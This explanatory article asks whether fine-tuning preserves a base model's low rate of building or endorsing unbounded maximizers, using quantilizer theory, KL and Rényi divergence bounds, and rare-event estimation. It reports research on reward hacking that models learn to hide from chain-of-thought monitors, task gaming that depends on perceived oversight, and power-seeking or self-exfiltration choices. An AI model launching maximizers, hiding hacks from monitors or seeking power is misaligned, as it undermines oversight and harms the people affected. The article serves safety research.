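# Whether fine-tuning preserves a base model's low propensity to build or endorse maximizers

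## What does it mean for fine-tuning to preserve a low propensity to build maximizers?

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts an AI model, already trained on a large body of text, to do some job better. Some proposals for safer AI start with a model that almost never builds, or recommends building, an agent that pursues a goal without limit, and then improve that model only mildly. These proposals fail if the improvement makes the rare behaviour common. Whether it can is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

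Suppose a hospital group asks an AI system for a staff rota covering forty wards. The system's designers meant it to optimize mildly, that is, to find a good rota and stop. The task is hard, though, and one available plan is to write a second program that searches for whatever scores highest on shifts covered, and to give it access to the personnel records. This plan takes little effort and will probably fill more shifts than the first system could alone. But nothing in the second program's design makes it stop at a good rota, or prevents it from altering staff qualification records if that would raise its score.

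*Mild optimization*, a wiki page on AI systems that don't try too hard, treats keeping such systems from building maximizers as the key subproblem. It compares a system that builds one to a very clever person who gets lazy and builds an artificial general intelligence to do the work, because that takes only a bounded amount of effort.

The second program in the rota case is a *successor*, meaning any agent or optimizing process that an AI system builds, launches or trains. It is also a *maximizer*, meaning an agent that searches for whatever scores highest on its objective, with no built-in limit on how hard it searches. A successor needn't be a maximizer. If the first system had launched another mild optimizer instead, its plan could still have counted as mild.

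A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to what a model might do or write in a given situation. The *reference policy* is the model that training starts from, and it is the baseline for measuring the effect of training. A policy's *tail mass* is the total probability it assigns to outputs in which the model builds or endorses a maximizer.

That total depends on what counts as a maximizer, and the boundary is blurry. *Mild optimization* points out that even a thermostat does some optimization, and that many steps of ordinary reasoning could as easily take the top-ranked option as a random good one. If every sorting routine counted, all models would build maximizers routinely. The worry is about open-ended search with enough reach to do damage, so any figure for tail mass depends on a judgment about how much reach is enough.

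### Why a modest goal is not enough

One possible solution to the rota problem is to use a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score clears a threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) gives the example of a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has reached the target and can leave the universe alone.

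Launching a maximizer also meets the satisficer's threshold, usually by a wide margin. If the threshold is a 95% chance of success, a plan with a 99.999999% chance meets it too, and the rule doesn't penalize any extreme actions that plan may involve. The maximizer also doesn't switch itself off when the satisficer has reached its target.

The missing property is reflective stability. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given a choice of how to construct a successor, it only constructs one that thinks similarly in that respect. A satisficer is not stable in this sense, because it will approve of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximizer. A paperclip maximizer is stable, because it only tries to build more paperclip maximizers. Stability is therefore desirable only in an agent whose way of thinking is already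 acceptable.

### Building a maximizer and endorsing one

In this body of theory, approving of a maximizer and building one are nearly equivalent, because an idealized agent does whatever it judges best. Language models don't always do what they judge best. A model builds a maximizer when it writes the code, starts the process and grants the permissions. It endorses one when it judges it to be good or recommends it, for example by telling a user who asks about setting up an unrestricted search over the hospital's records that it's a good idea.

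Training could change a model's propensity to build maximizers without changing its propensity to endorse them, or the reverse. It changes a model's outputs in the situations it covers, and affects other situations only as far as the change generalizes. If developers reward a model for finishing software tasks, and launching an aggressive search process helps finish them, training will make launches more likely, even though no one asks the model for its opinion of the practice during training. If they instead fine-tune it on written questions and answers about AI safety, it may reliably advise against maximizers with no change in the commands it enters two hundred steps into a long job.

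A questionnaire and a test with working tools measure different tail masses, so a low figure on the first is weak evidence about the second. Endorsing a maximizer and building one also cause harm differently. A person may reject a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it, but a launched process may not need anyone's approval.

### The quantilizer and its cap

In 2015–16, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a *quantilizer* that partly addresses this. It takes a reference distribution over possible outputs, ranks the outputs by a score, and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks a random output from the best 1%. With q = 1 it imitates the reference, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer over the outputs the reference can produce. The reference distribution might be the actions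 a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

MIRI's *New paper* reports that Taylor wants such a thing because a score seldom captures everything its designers care about. For example, a maximizer whose only task is to make money on the stock market doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. The quantilizer is a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It uses the score to get better results and the reference to stay close to strategies that people would find normal.

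We can easily prove how close the quantilizer is to the reference. Let γ(a) be the probability of output a under the reference and Q(a) be its probability under the quantilizer.

1. If a is in the top fraction, then Q(a) = γ(a)/q, because the quantilizer keeps those outputs in their old proportions and scales their total up from q to 1.
2. If a is outside the top fraction, then Q(a) = 0. Either way, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

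*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also covers the one special case, an output that straddles the threshold. That output receives only the probability left after the outputs above it have received theirs, which is at most γ(a)/q.

So no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. Summing over all the outputs that build maximizers gives the same limit for the tail mass. If the tail mass was one in a million under the reference, a 0.01-quantilizer can raise it to at most one in ten thousand. Likewise, the expected harm from relying on a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times the expected harm from relying on the reference. This holds whatever the harms are, so the designer doesn't need to list them, which makes the idea attractive to people who expect to have overlooked some.

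The cap stops being useful as the tail mass gets close to q. Suppose one plan in 200 under the reference launches a maximizer, and all of these plans score very well, which is why people worry about them. They then fill half of the top 1%, so a 0.01-quantilizer launches a maximizer half the time.

The second catch is that an "output" has to mean the whole course of action. An agent that quantilizes each step separately can multiply the probability of a course of action by up to 1/q at every step, so ten steps at q = 0.5 can make it up to 1,024 times as likely. Building a successor takes many small steps, most of which look unremarkable on their own. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the design's known weaknesses.

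### Would a quantilizer stay mild?

MIRI's answer to the rota problem is that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if it deems doing so "bizarre", even where delegation would get the best score. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, argues that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents.

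These positions are more similar than they seem. A quantilizer has no specific penalty for building maximizers, so it avoids building them only to the extent that the reference policy does, and it can be up to 1/q times as likely to build one.

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen (2023) wrote that quantilizers "aren't always reflectively stable" and might create a maximizer when they build a successor. Gillen also gave the clearest argument that they are stable under the right assumption, in a comment on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*. That post describes an agent that treats its own score, U, as a corrupted copy of the true utility, V. The agent assumes only that U and V differ by at most some small amount ε on average over the reference distribution. Its best response is to quantilize, because any single high-scoring choice might be one where U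 is badly wrong, while a random pick from a broad band of good choices probably won't be. The agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting itself as a maximizer.

Gillen comments that the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about ε. An example is an agent that chooses a policy once and then follows it, where some of the policies it could choose would build a harmful optimizer.

- Such a policy can only be a danger if it scores high on U, since otherwise the quantilizer would never select it. It does badly on V, so the gap between U and V is large there.
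- The average gap is at most ε. Policies with a gap of Δ or more can therefore have a total reference probability of at most ε/Δ.
- By the 1/q cap, the quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most ε/(qΔ).

If utilities range from 0 to 1, ε is 0.0001, Δ is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the chance of launching a harmful optimizer is at most 2%. The argument also applies to agents that act step by step, provided that they draw each action from the quantilizer's distribution over whole policies, conditional on their earlier actions.

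Another commenter replied in the same thread that if every quantilizer counts as having such a bound, then every quantilizer should be reflectively stable. The commenter argued that this can't be right, because the reference distribution could consist of actions that turn the agent into something other than a quantilizer. Gillen agreed that simply assuming the bound seems wrong. The commenter then gave a less extreme case, in which the reference distribution is human-like behaviour, which plausibly includes creating successor agents. If that distribution gives equal probability to building a quantilizer and building a plain optimizer, it is hard to see why a quantilizer would favour building another quantilizer.

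Gillen is, if anything, more pessimistic about the difficulty. In Gillen's view, simple distributions over policies don't clearly separate the policies that create optimizers from the rest, so those policies always make up most of the probability in some region at the top of the ranking.

The argument looks valid, but it is far from a guarantee. It makes an agent's stability depend on the reference probability of policies that build harmful optimizers. If that probability is tiny, a mild optimizer is very likely to stay mild. But it is hard to tell whether the probability is tiny for any existing model, or whether it stays tiny after the training that developers actually use.

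### From quantilizers to fine-tuning

Running a quantilizer on top of a language model takes a lot of compute. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the simple method, which is to draw many samples from the model and return the best one. At q = 0.01, that means about a hundred samples for each answer. Developers who want a better model usually change the model itself, in one of two ways.

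In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts and the responses they want, then adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check such as software tests. Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody to supply an example of the behaviour, while reinforcement learning needs only that the model sometimes produces it and that the grader scores it highly. Reinforcement learning is therefore the more obvious threat when a model is safe only because it rarely behaves in a certain way.

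Developers often add a term to reinforcement learning that discourages the model from drifting too far from the reference policy. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). Take an output that the trained policy produces, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that quantity over everything the trained policy does:

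KL(π‖γ) = average over a drawn from π of ln[π(a)/γ(a)]

Here π is the trained policy, γ is the reference, and the divergence is measured in nats. A divergence of zero means the two policies are identical. For a quantilizer (leaving aside ties at the threshold), the ratio of π to γ is 1/q for every output it produces, so its divergence is ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. But because the divergence is an average, another policy with the same divergence can multiply the probability of one rare output by far more than a hundred.

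Gillen noted that fine-tuned models act a lot like mild optimizers, and gave a training objective that would produce a quantilizer exactly. Each output gets a weight f(a), and the policy is trained to maximize the average of ln f(a) minus its KL divergence from the reference. The optimal policy is the reference reweighted by f. If f is 1 for outputs in the top fraction and 0 for all others, this policy is the quantilizer, with the same cap. A smoother f between 0 and 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero and also has a cap, equal to one divided by the average of f under the reference.

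That result describes the end point of ideal training with a particular kind of score, and a different score would change the cap. Real training may also stop somewhere else. Gillen also raised the possibility that a model trained this way pretends to optimize less strongly than it does in order to satisfy the objective.

Carey's experiments give some idea of how much is lost in practice. Carey built quantilizers by training small networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a deliberately flawed score. Carey notes that these networks have only samples from the reference distribution and only approximate a quantilizer, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning did well on the flawed score but badly at the real task, where the quantilizers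 did better. The 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in pinball, the only task where the theory offers a guarantee. None of the tasks offered an opportunity to build a successor.

### Rare in which model?

People use "base model" for two different starting points. A *pretrained model* has learned only to predict text. An *assistant model* has been trained further to answer as one fairly consistent character, usually helpful and cautious. Either can serve as the reference policy, and "rare in the base model" means something different for each.

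A pretrained model continues a document in the voice of whoever might have written it, so it has no single character. A low propensity to build maximizers means that text in which somebody builds one is an unlikely continuation of a given prompt, and a different prompt may change that probability completely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt telling the model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish a task, and notes that the model might still write as a person who only thinks of themselves as good. Selecting harder for impressive answers makes this worse, because the more unlikely the outputs, the greater the chance that the model is writing as something nonhuman, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

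An assistant model has a low propensity to build maximizers if its character seldom builds them. The propensity may be low because the behaviour was always unlikely, or because earlier training made it less likely. A propensity lowered by training could be easier to raise again if the model lost only the habit of building maximizers and kept the ability.

The choice of baseline also changes the measured result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pretrained model launches a maximizer in one run in 1,000 on some set of hard tasks, that assistant training reduces this to one in 100,000, and that a later round of reinforcement learning raises it back to one in 1,000. The behaviour is then a hundred times more common than it was in the assistant, but no more common than in the pretrained model. Limiting drift from the assistant protects the gains of assistant training, while limiting drift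 from the pretrained model doesn't and may even pull the model back towards imitating its pretraining text.

The base model and the fine-tuned model both differ from the people whose behaviour everyone was originally content with. *Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions would come from. A model that approximates human conduct well on average may approximate it badly in rare cases.

### Two meanings of "preserve"

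"Fine-tuning preserves a low propensity to build maximizers" could mean that the probability of this behaviour is still small after training, or that it hasn't grown by more than some factor. The *amplification factor* is the probability of the behaviour after training divided by its probability under the reference policy. A quantilizer keeps this factor at or below 1/q.

Limited amplification and a low absolute probability are separate claims, and either can hold without the other. If training takes a behaviour from one run in a billion to one in 100,000, the amplification factor is 10,000, but the behaviour is still rare by most standards. If it goes from 2% to 20%, the factor is only ten, but one run in five now launches a maximizer. A limit on amplification guarantees a low final probability only if the starting probability multiplied by that limit is still low. A low probability after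 one round of training may be luck, and it doesn't guarantee a low probability after the next. Amplification also multiplies across rounds, so three rounds that each stay within a factor of 100 can together reach a factor of a million.

How low the propensity must be depends on how the model is used. A model that does a million tasks a day and launches a maximizer in one of every 100,000 will launch about ten a day, and one success may be enough to cause the harm. It also depends on which tasks are included in the average. Most requests give a model no occasion to build anything, so the average over all requests can stay low while the rate rises sharply on long, difficult jobs, where handing the work to a stronger optimizer helps most.

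## How could anyone know that the propensity is low to begin with?

A limit on amplification is useful only if we know roughly what the starting probability is. That probability is hard to estimate by running the reference policy many times and counting how often it launches a maximizer. If launches are rare enough to be reassuring, the count will nearly always be zero, which is consistent with a very wide range of probabilities.

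### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose each run launches a maximizer with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a launch is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which such a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

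By the *rule of three*, a developer who sees a model launch no maximizers in 3,000 runs can say with 95% confidence that the chance of it launching one in a given run is below about one in 1,000. A model that does a million such tasks a day could still launch up to a thousand maximizers a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a maximizer.

Later training makes the requirement stricter. If it can multiply the probability by up to A, and developers want the final probability to be at most t, they need about 3A/t clean runs beforehand. If A is 100, the cap for a 0.01-quantilizer, and t is one in 10,000, they need about three million.

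Three million answers to a questionnaire are affordable, but three million jobs with working tools, each perhaps hundreds of steps long, would cost far more. Someone also has to judge whether the process the model started in each job was a maximizer. If the judge misses half of the maximizers, the bound doubles to 6/n. False alarms are also a problem, because wrongly flagging even one harmless run in 10,000 would leave about 300 of the three million runs to check by hand.

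Taking more samples doesn't make the method work for very rare events. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the probability is well below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the observed rate is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Gillen, whose argument that quantilizers are stable needs this probability to be tiny, also worries that learning by experiment that an agent is safe requires running it many times, and so sampling its most dangerous behaviour. Testers can put the agent in a sandbox, cut off from anything it could damage, but then they don't learn how it behaves outside the sandbox.

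### One model, many rates

The rule of three also applies only to the kinds of prompt that the testers sampled. Writing a poem gives a model almost no occasion to build an optimizer, but training and launching optimizers may be part of automating a research programme.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 999 requests in 1,000 are like the poem and never lead to a launch, and the remaining one is a research job that leads to a launch 1% of the time. The overall rate is then one launch per 100,000 requests. A tester who draws 3,000 requests at random gets about three research jobs and will almost certainly see no launches, whereas a tester who runs 300 research jobs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If customers discover that the model is good at research and such jobs grow to a tenth of all requests, the overall rate rises to one in 1,000 without any change in the model.

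A single figure for "the base model" therefore reflects a particular mix of requests, and it can mislead anyone who has a different mix. The wording of a request matters too. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt that describes its author as "extremely capable" as well as good, and expects it to produce better work but also higher odds of a bad outcome, such as a well-meant technology that makes engineered pandemics more likely.

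The model's beliefs about its situation can also change the rate. *Why do models task game* examines *task gaming*, in which a model gets credit for a task without properly doing it. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended causally on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success earned points. If building maximizers works the same way, a closely watched test will underestimate the rate on jobs that the model believes nobody is checking.

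### Do most policies build optimizers?

Because testing takes so many resources, a theoretical reason to expect a low rate would be valuable. But Gillen claims that simple distributions over policies don't separate out the ones that create optimizers, which is a reason not to expect a low rate.

The claim concerns *priors*, which are distributions that somebody specifies before observing any behaviour. Simple priors typically favour policies with short descriptions, and the rota task suggests why these include policies that create optimizers. A policy that builds the rota directly needs long rules about leave, qualifications and night shifts. "Write a program that searches for the highest-scoring rota, and run it" fits on one line, and almost the same line would work for any other task. Such policies therefore get a fair amount of probability, and ranking by score then moves them to the top.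 Gillen adds that the default way to achieve a difficult task involves creating new optimization procedures, which by default won't have the safeguards of the original.

The commenter who debated this with Gillen meant a different distribution, an accurate record of how some acceptably safe agent behaves, such as people doing a particular job through a particular interface. People rarely launch maximizers in their ordinary activities. A ward manager filling a rota, for example, mostly moves names around a spreadsheet. The record wouldn't include actions that turn a quantilizer into something else, because people aren't quantilizers.

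These views are compatible. Plans that build maximizers may dominate the top of the ranking under either distribution, and the chance that a quantilizer picks one depends on how large that top region is compared with q. The region may be only the top millonth of human plans, which a 0.01-quantilizer would seldom sample from, but the whole top 1% of plans under a simple prior.

A language model learns from human text, so its behaviour on everyday tasks is probably closer to the human record than to a simple prior. But the text includes reinforcement learning code and stories about runaway machines, and a request to automate research makes that material relevant. People who automate research also launch optimizers as part of their work. The human record is most reassuring for tasks that people already do without a powerful optimizer, which are also the tasks where an AI system adds least. Gillen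 similarly complained that a distribution of only approved behaviours would restrict the system's capabilities too much. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives an example of this trade-off, in which one draw from a model of good people is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers studying rare behaviour can calculate how likely the model is to write a given sentence even if it never writes it.

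Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method estimates how high these will go as the number of queries grows:

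1. Find the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set, of perhaps 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a smaller fraction, such as the top one in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, justifies the straight line because the far tail of a broad class of distributions looks straight on this kind of plot. On such a line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has −ln p = 16, or a chance of about one in nine million, and the worst of 1,000 has −ln p = 12, or about one in 160,000. The factor is 0.75, so the forecast for the worst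 of 100,000 queries is 12 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 6.75, or about one in 850. A tester who took one answer per query would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong in the first 1,000.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using queries designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000. These are good results for so little data, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a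 bell curve to all the scores.

In another experiment, closer to the subject of maximizers, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular use, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions where one option was to gain power, avoid being taken offline or move its own weights elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the harder cases where no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not. Picking an option from a list is closer to endorsing a maximizer than to building one, and they warn that answers to such questions might not match behaviour on open-ended prompts.

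The method has other limits. It fits a line to only ten points, so an unlucky test set can skew the result. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. They also always drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so the method doesn't account for customers moving from poems to research.

It is also much harder to apply when the behaviour isn't a fixed sentence. Many different programs would count as maximizers, and a model might assemble one over hundreds of steps. The remaining option is to sample repeatedly from each query and count how often the behaviour appears. Jones and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, taking 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced any hits. If the behaviour never appears in the samples, there are no points to fit a line to.

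### Estimating what nobody has seen

Wu and Hilton studied how to estimate the probability of events too rare to turn up in any practical test. They used small language models, with one, two or four layers, and asked how often a random input would make a particular *token* (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and they kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

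*Importance sampling*, the first approach, draws inputs from a skewed distribution where the event is more common, then corrects for the skew. Suppose the event occurs for one in a million ordinary inputs but one in ten skewed inputs, and each input that triggers it is 100,000 times as common under the skewed distribution. Weighting each occurrence by 1/100,000 gives the ordinary rate of 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, and a thousand skewed samples are plenty to estimate it.

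The second approach uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally to produce an output. Wu and Hilton split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, so n real samples yielded n² artificial ones. They then counted how many artificial activations would produce the token.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, even though the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that builds a maximizer only under some obscure condition could pose the same problem.

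*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so it returns an estimate of zero. The activation method treats its two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton also used the true probabilities to adjust all the estimates before scoring them, but nobody would have those probabilities in a real application.

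Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the algorithm discards the activations furthest from producing the token, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. It then multiplies the step probabilities to get its estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to train further would probably want that heavier penalty.

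All of these results concern single tokens and tiny models. Wu and Hilton say that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long stretches of text or carrying out a plan. They suggest defining the event by a second model's output, for instance its classification of whether a program contains bugs. The same approach could work for whether a program launches an unlimited search. Neither pair of researchers tried this.

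### When training hides the behaviour

If the reference policy is an assistant model, its developers have probably trained it against bad behaviour they noticed. That training may have made the behaviour rarer, or only harder to notice.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about *reward hacking*, which means scoring well through a shortcut that the developers didn't intend. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk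 of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less.

A developer who measured amplification by counting hacking terms would have found a factor of 0.39, but judging the solutions gives a factor of about 1.26. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, silent hacks became about four times as common.

This was one small run, and the effect may not be universal. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier studies as inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning makes a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the broader concern that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe may push a model towards kinds they are more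 likely to miss. It adds that training on scenarios built to tempt the model may teach it to recognize tests.

Developers can correct for hidden behaviour if they know how much of it they miss. At the end of Google's run, a monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have caught only 63.6% of all hacks, which raises the rule-of-three bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Google could work out what share of hacks went unmentioned because the solutions themselves contained signs of hacking. To do the same for maximizers, developers would have to check the programs the model launches without relying on the model's account of them.

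## How much can a rare behaviour grow within a KL budget?

Suppose a model launches a maximizer in one run in a million. Its developers then train it under a *KL budget*, a hard upper limit on the KL divergence over a whole episode (one complete run at a task). Even a budget of one nat allows the model to launch a maximizer in almost one run in ten.

### The budget inequality

Let p be the probability that the reference policy launches a maximizer during an episode, and let s be the same probability after training. The smallest KL divergence that can take the model from p to s follows in four steps:

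1. The probability of any particular launching episode is the probability of launching at all, multiplied by the probability of that episode given a launch. Its log ratio is therefore ln(s/p), plus a remainder that compares how the two policies go about launching.
2. In the same way, the log ratio of an episode without a launch is ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) plus a remainder.
3. A fraction s of the trained policy's episodes contain a launch, so the average log ratio is s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)), plus the average remainder.
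4. The average remainder is itself an average of KL divergences, which are never negative.

The budget must therefore satisfy

KL budget ≥ s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

This is a case of a general rule called data processing. Merging outcomes into groups can lower the divergence between two distributions but never raise it. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) includes the rule in its survey of these measures.

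A policy can reach this limit exactly. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the divergence in the same way, into one part for the choice of action and another for its wording, and notes that the wording part is smallest when the trained policy keeps the reference's wording. A policy can therefore launch more maximizers with the least divergence by launching them in the same ways as before, only more often, and changing nothing else, so it would look entirely normal in every episode without a launch.

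If the behaviour becomes certain, s is 1 and the right-hand side reduces to ln(1/p), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million behaviour. Ten nats are enough to make certain any behaviour the reference shows at least once in 22,026 episodes, and 20 nats are enough for once in 485 million. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same threshold through an upper bound on the event's new probability, which is 100% once the divergence exceeds ln(1/p).

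A rare behaviour can still grow a lot within a smaller budget. With p at one in a million and a budget of 1 nat, solving the inequality numerically gives s ≈ 9.5%. The 9.5% of episodes that launch a maximizer are each about 95,000 times as likely as before, a log ratio of about 11.5, so they contribute 1.09 nats to the average. The other 90.5% are slightly less likely than before, which lowers the average by 0.09 nats. A budget of 0.1 nats allows a launch rate of about 1.2%, and even 0.01 nats allows about 0.16%, which is 1,600 times the starting rate.

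*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states in its introduction that limiting the KL divergence from a base policy ensures that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under that policy stay very unlikely. This is true only if the KL budget is very tight. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below one in 10,000 would require a budget of about 0.00036 nats for the whole episode. A 0.01-quantilizer gives the same guarantee with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, nearly 13,000 times as much.

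### One nat under three measures

The KL divergence belongs to a family called the *Rényi divergences*. Each has an order, α, and a higher order gives more weight to outputs whose probability has grown a lot. For orders above 1, the definition is

D_α(π‖γ) = 1/(α − 1) × ln of the average, over a drawn from π, of [π(a)/γ(a)]^(α − 1),

where π is the trained policy and γ is the reference. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is the logarithm of the average ratio, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm. At order infinity it is the logarithm of the single largest ratio, so limiting it means imposing a *density cap*, a limit on the amplification factor of every single output. As van Erven and Harremoës show, the divergence never falls as the order rises, so a limit of 1 nat gets stricter with each step up the family.

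The order-2 limit is easy to work out. The ratio is s/p in episodes with a launch and, at its most even, (1 − s)/(1 − p) in the rest. Holding the logarithm of the average ratio to 1 means that

s²/p + (1 − s)²/(1 − p) ≤ e,

which rearranges to s ≤ p + √(p(1 − p)(e − 1)). With p at one in a million, s can't exceed about 0.13%. The density cap takes even less work: no output can become more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, so s is at most 2.7 in a million.

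The highest launch rates that each limit allows, for four starting probabilities, are:

| Starting probability | KL budget of 1 nat | Order-2 limit of 1 nat | Density cap of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 4.2% | 0.27% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.13% | 2.7 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 41 in a million | 2.7 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 1.3 in a million | 2.7 in a trillion |

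The permitted final rate is proportional to the starting rate under the density cap, and roughly proportional to its square root under the order-2 limit. Under the KL budget, it depends mostly on the logarithm of the starting rate, so lowering the starting rate from one in a million to one in a trillion only reduces the permitted final rate from 9.5% to 4.3%.

This affects how much testing is worth doing. By the rule of three, the first row of the table requires about 3,000 clean runs and the second about three million. If the developers then train under a density cap, the extra testing lowers their guaranteed upper bound a thousandfold. If they train under a KL budget of 1 nat, it lowers the bound only from 22% to 9.5%, which hardly seems to justify the extra runs.

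### Why an average permits what a cap forbids

A quantilizer with q = 1/e, which samples from the top 37% of the reference's outputs, also has a KL divergence of exactly 1 nat. A KL budget therefore treats it as equally close to the reference as the policy that launches maximizers 9.5% of the time. Every output the quantilizer produces is e times as likely as under the reference, so the log ratio is 1 in every episode. The other policy has the same average log ratio, but its probability ratio is enormous in a few episodes and just under one in the rest.

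Higher-order divergences distinguish the quantilizer from the launching policy. Van Erven and Harremoës find that restricting a distribution to some set of outcomes, as a quantilizer does, gives the same divergence at every order, so the quantilizer's divergence stays at 1 nat. The launching policy's divergence is 1 nat at order 1, about 9.1 nats at order 2 and about 11.5 nats at order infinity.

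Statisticians face the same problem when they stress-test models of rare failures. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) shows that bounding quantities that depend on the tail of a distribution requires controlling all the moments of the log ratio, including its spread and extremes. The KL divergence is only the first moment, the mean.

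Any order above 1 gives a usable limit on rare events. If the divergence of order α is at most K, then

s ≤ (e^K × p)^((α − 1)/α).

With K at 1 nat and p at one in a million, this formula gives about 0.16% at order 2 (slightly looser than the exact 0.13%), 0.02% at order 3 and ten in a million at order 10. As α falls towards 1, the exponent falls towards zero and the bound rises towards 100%, where it rules nothing out. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), which uses these divergences to measure how much a computation reveals about the people in its data, notes that lowering the order shrinks the divergence but also loosens the bound by reducing its exponent.

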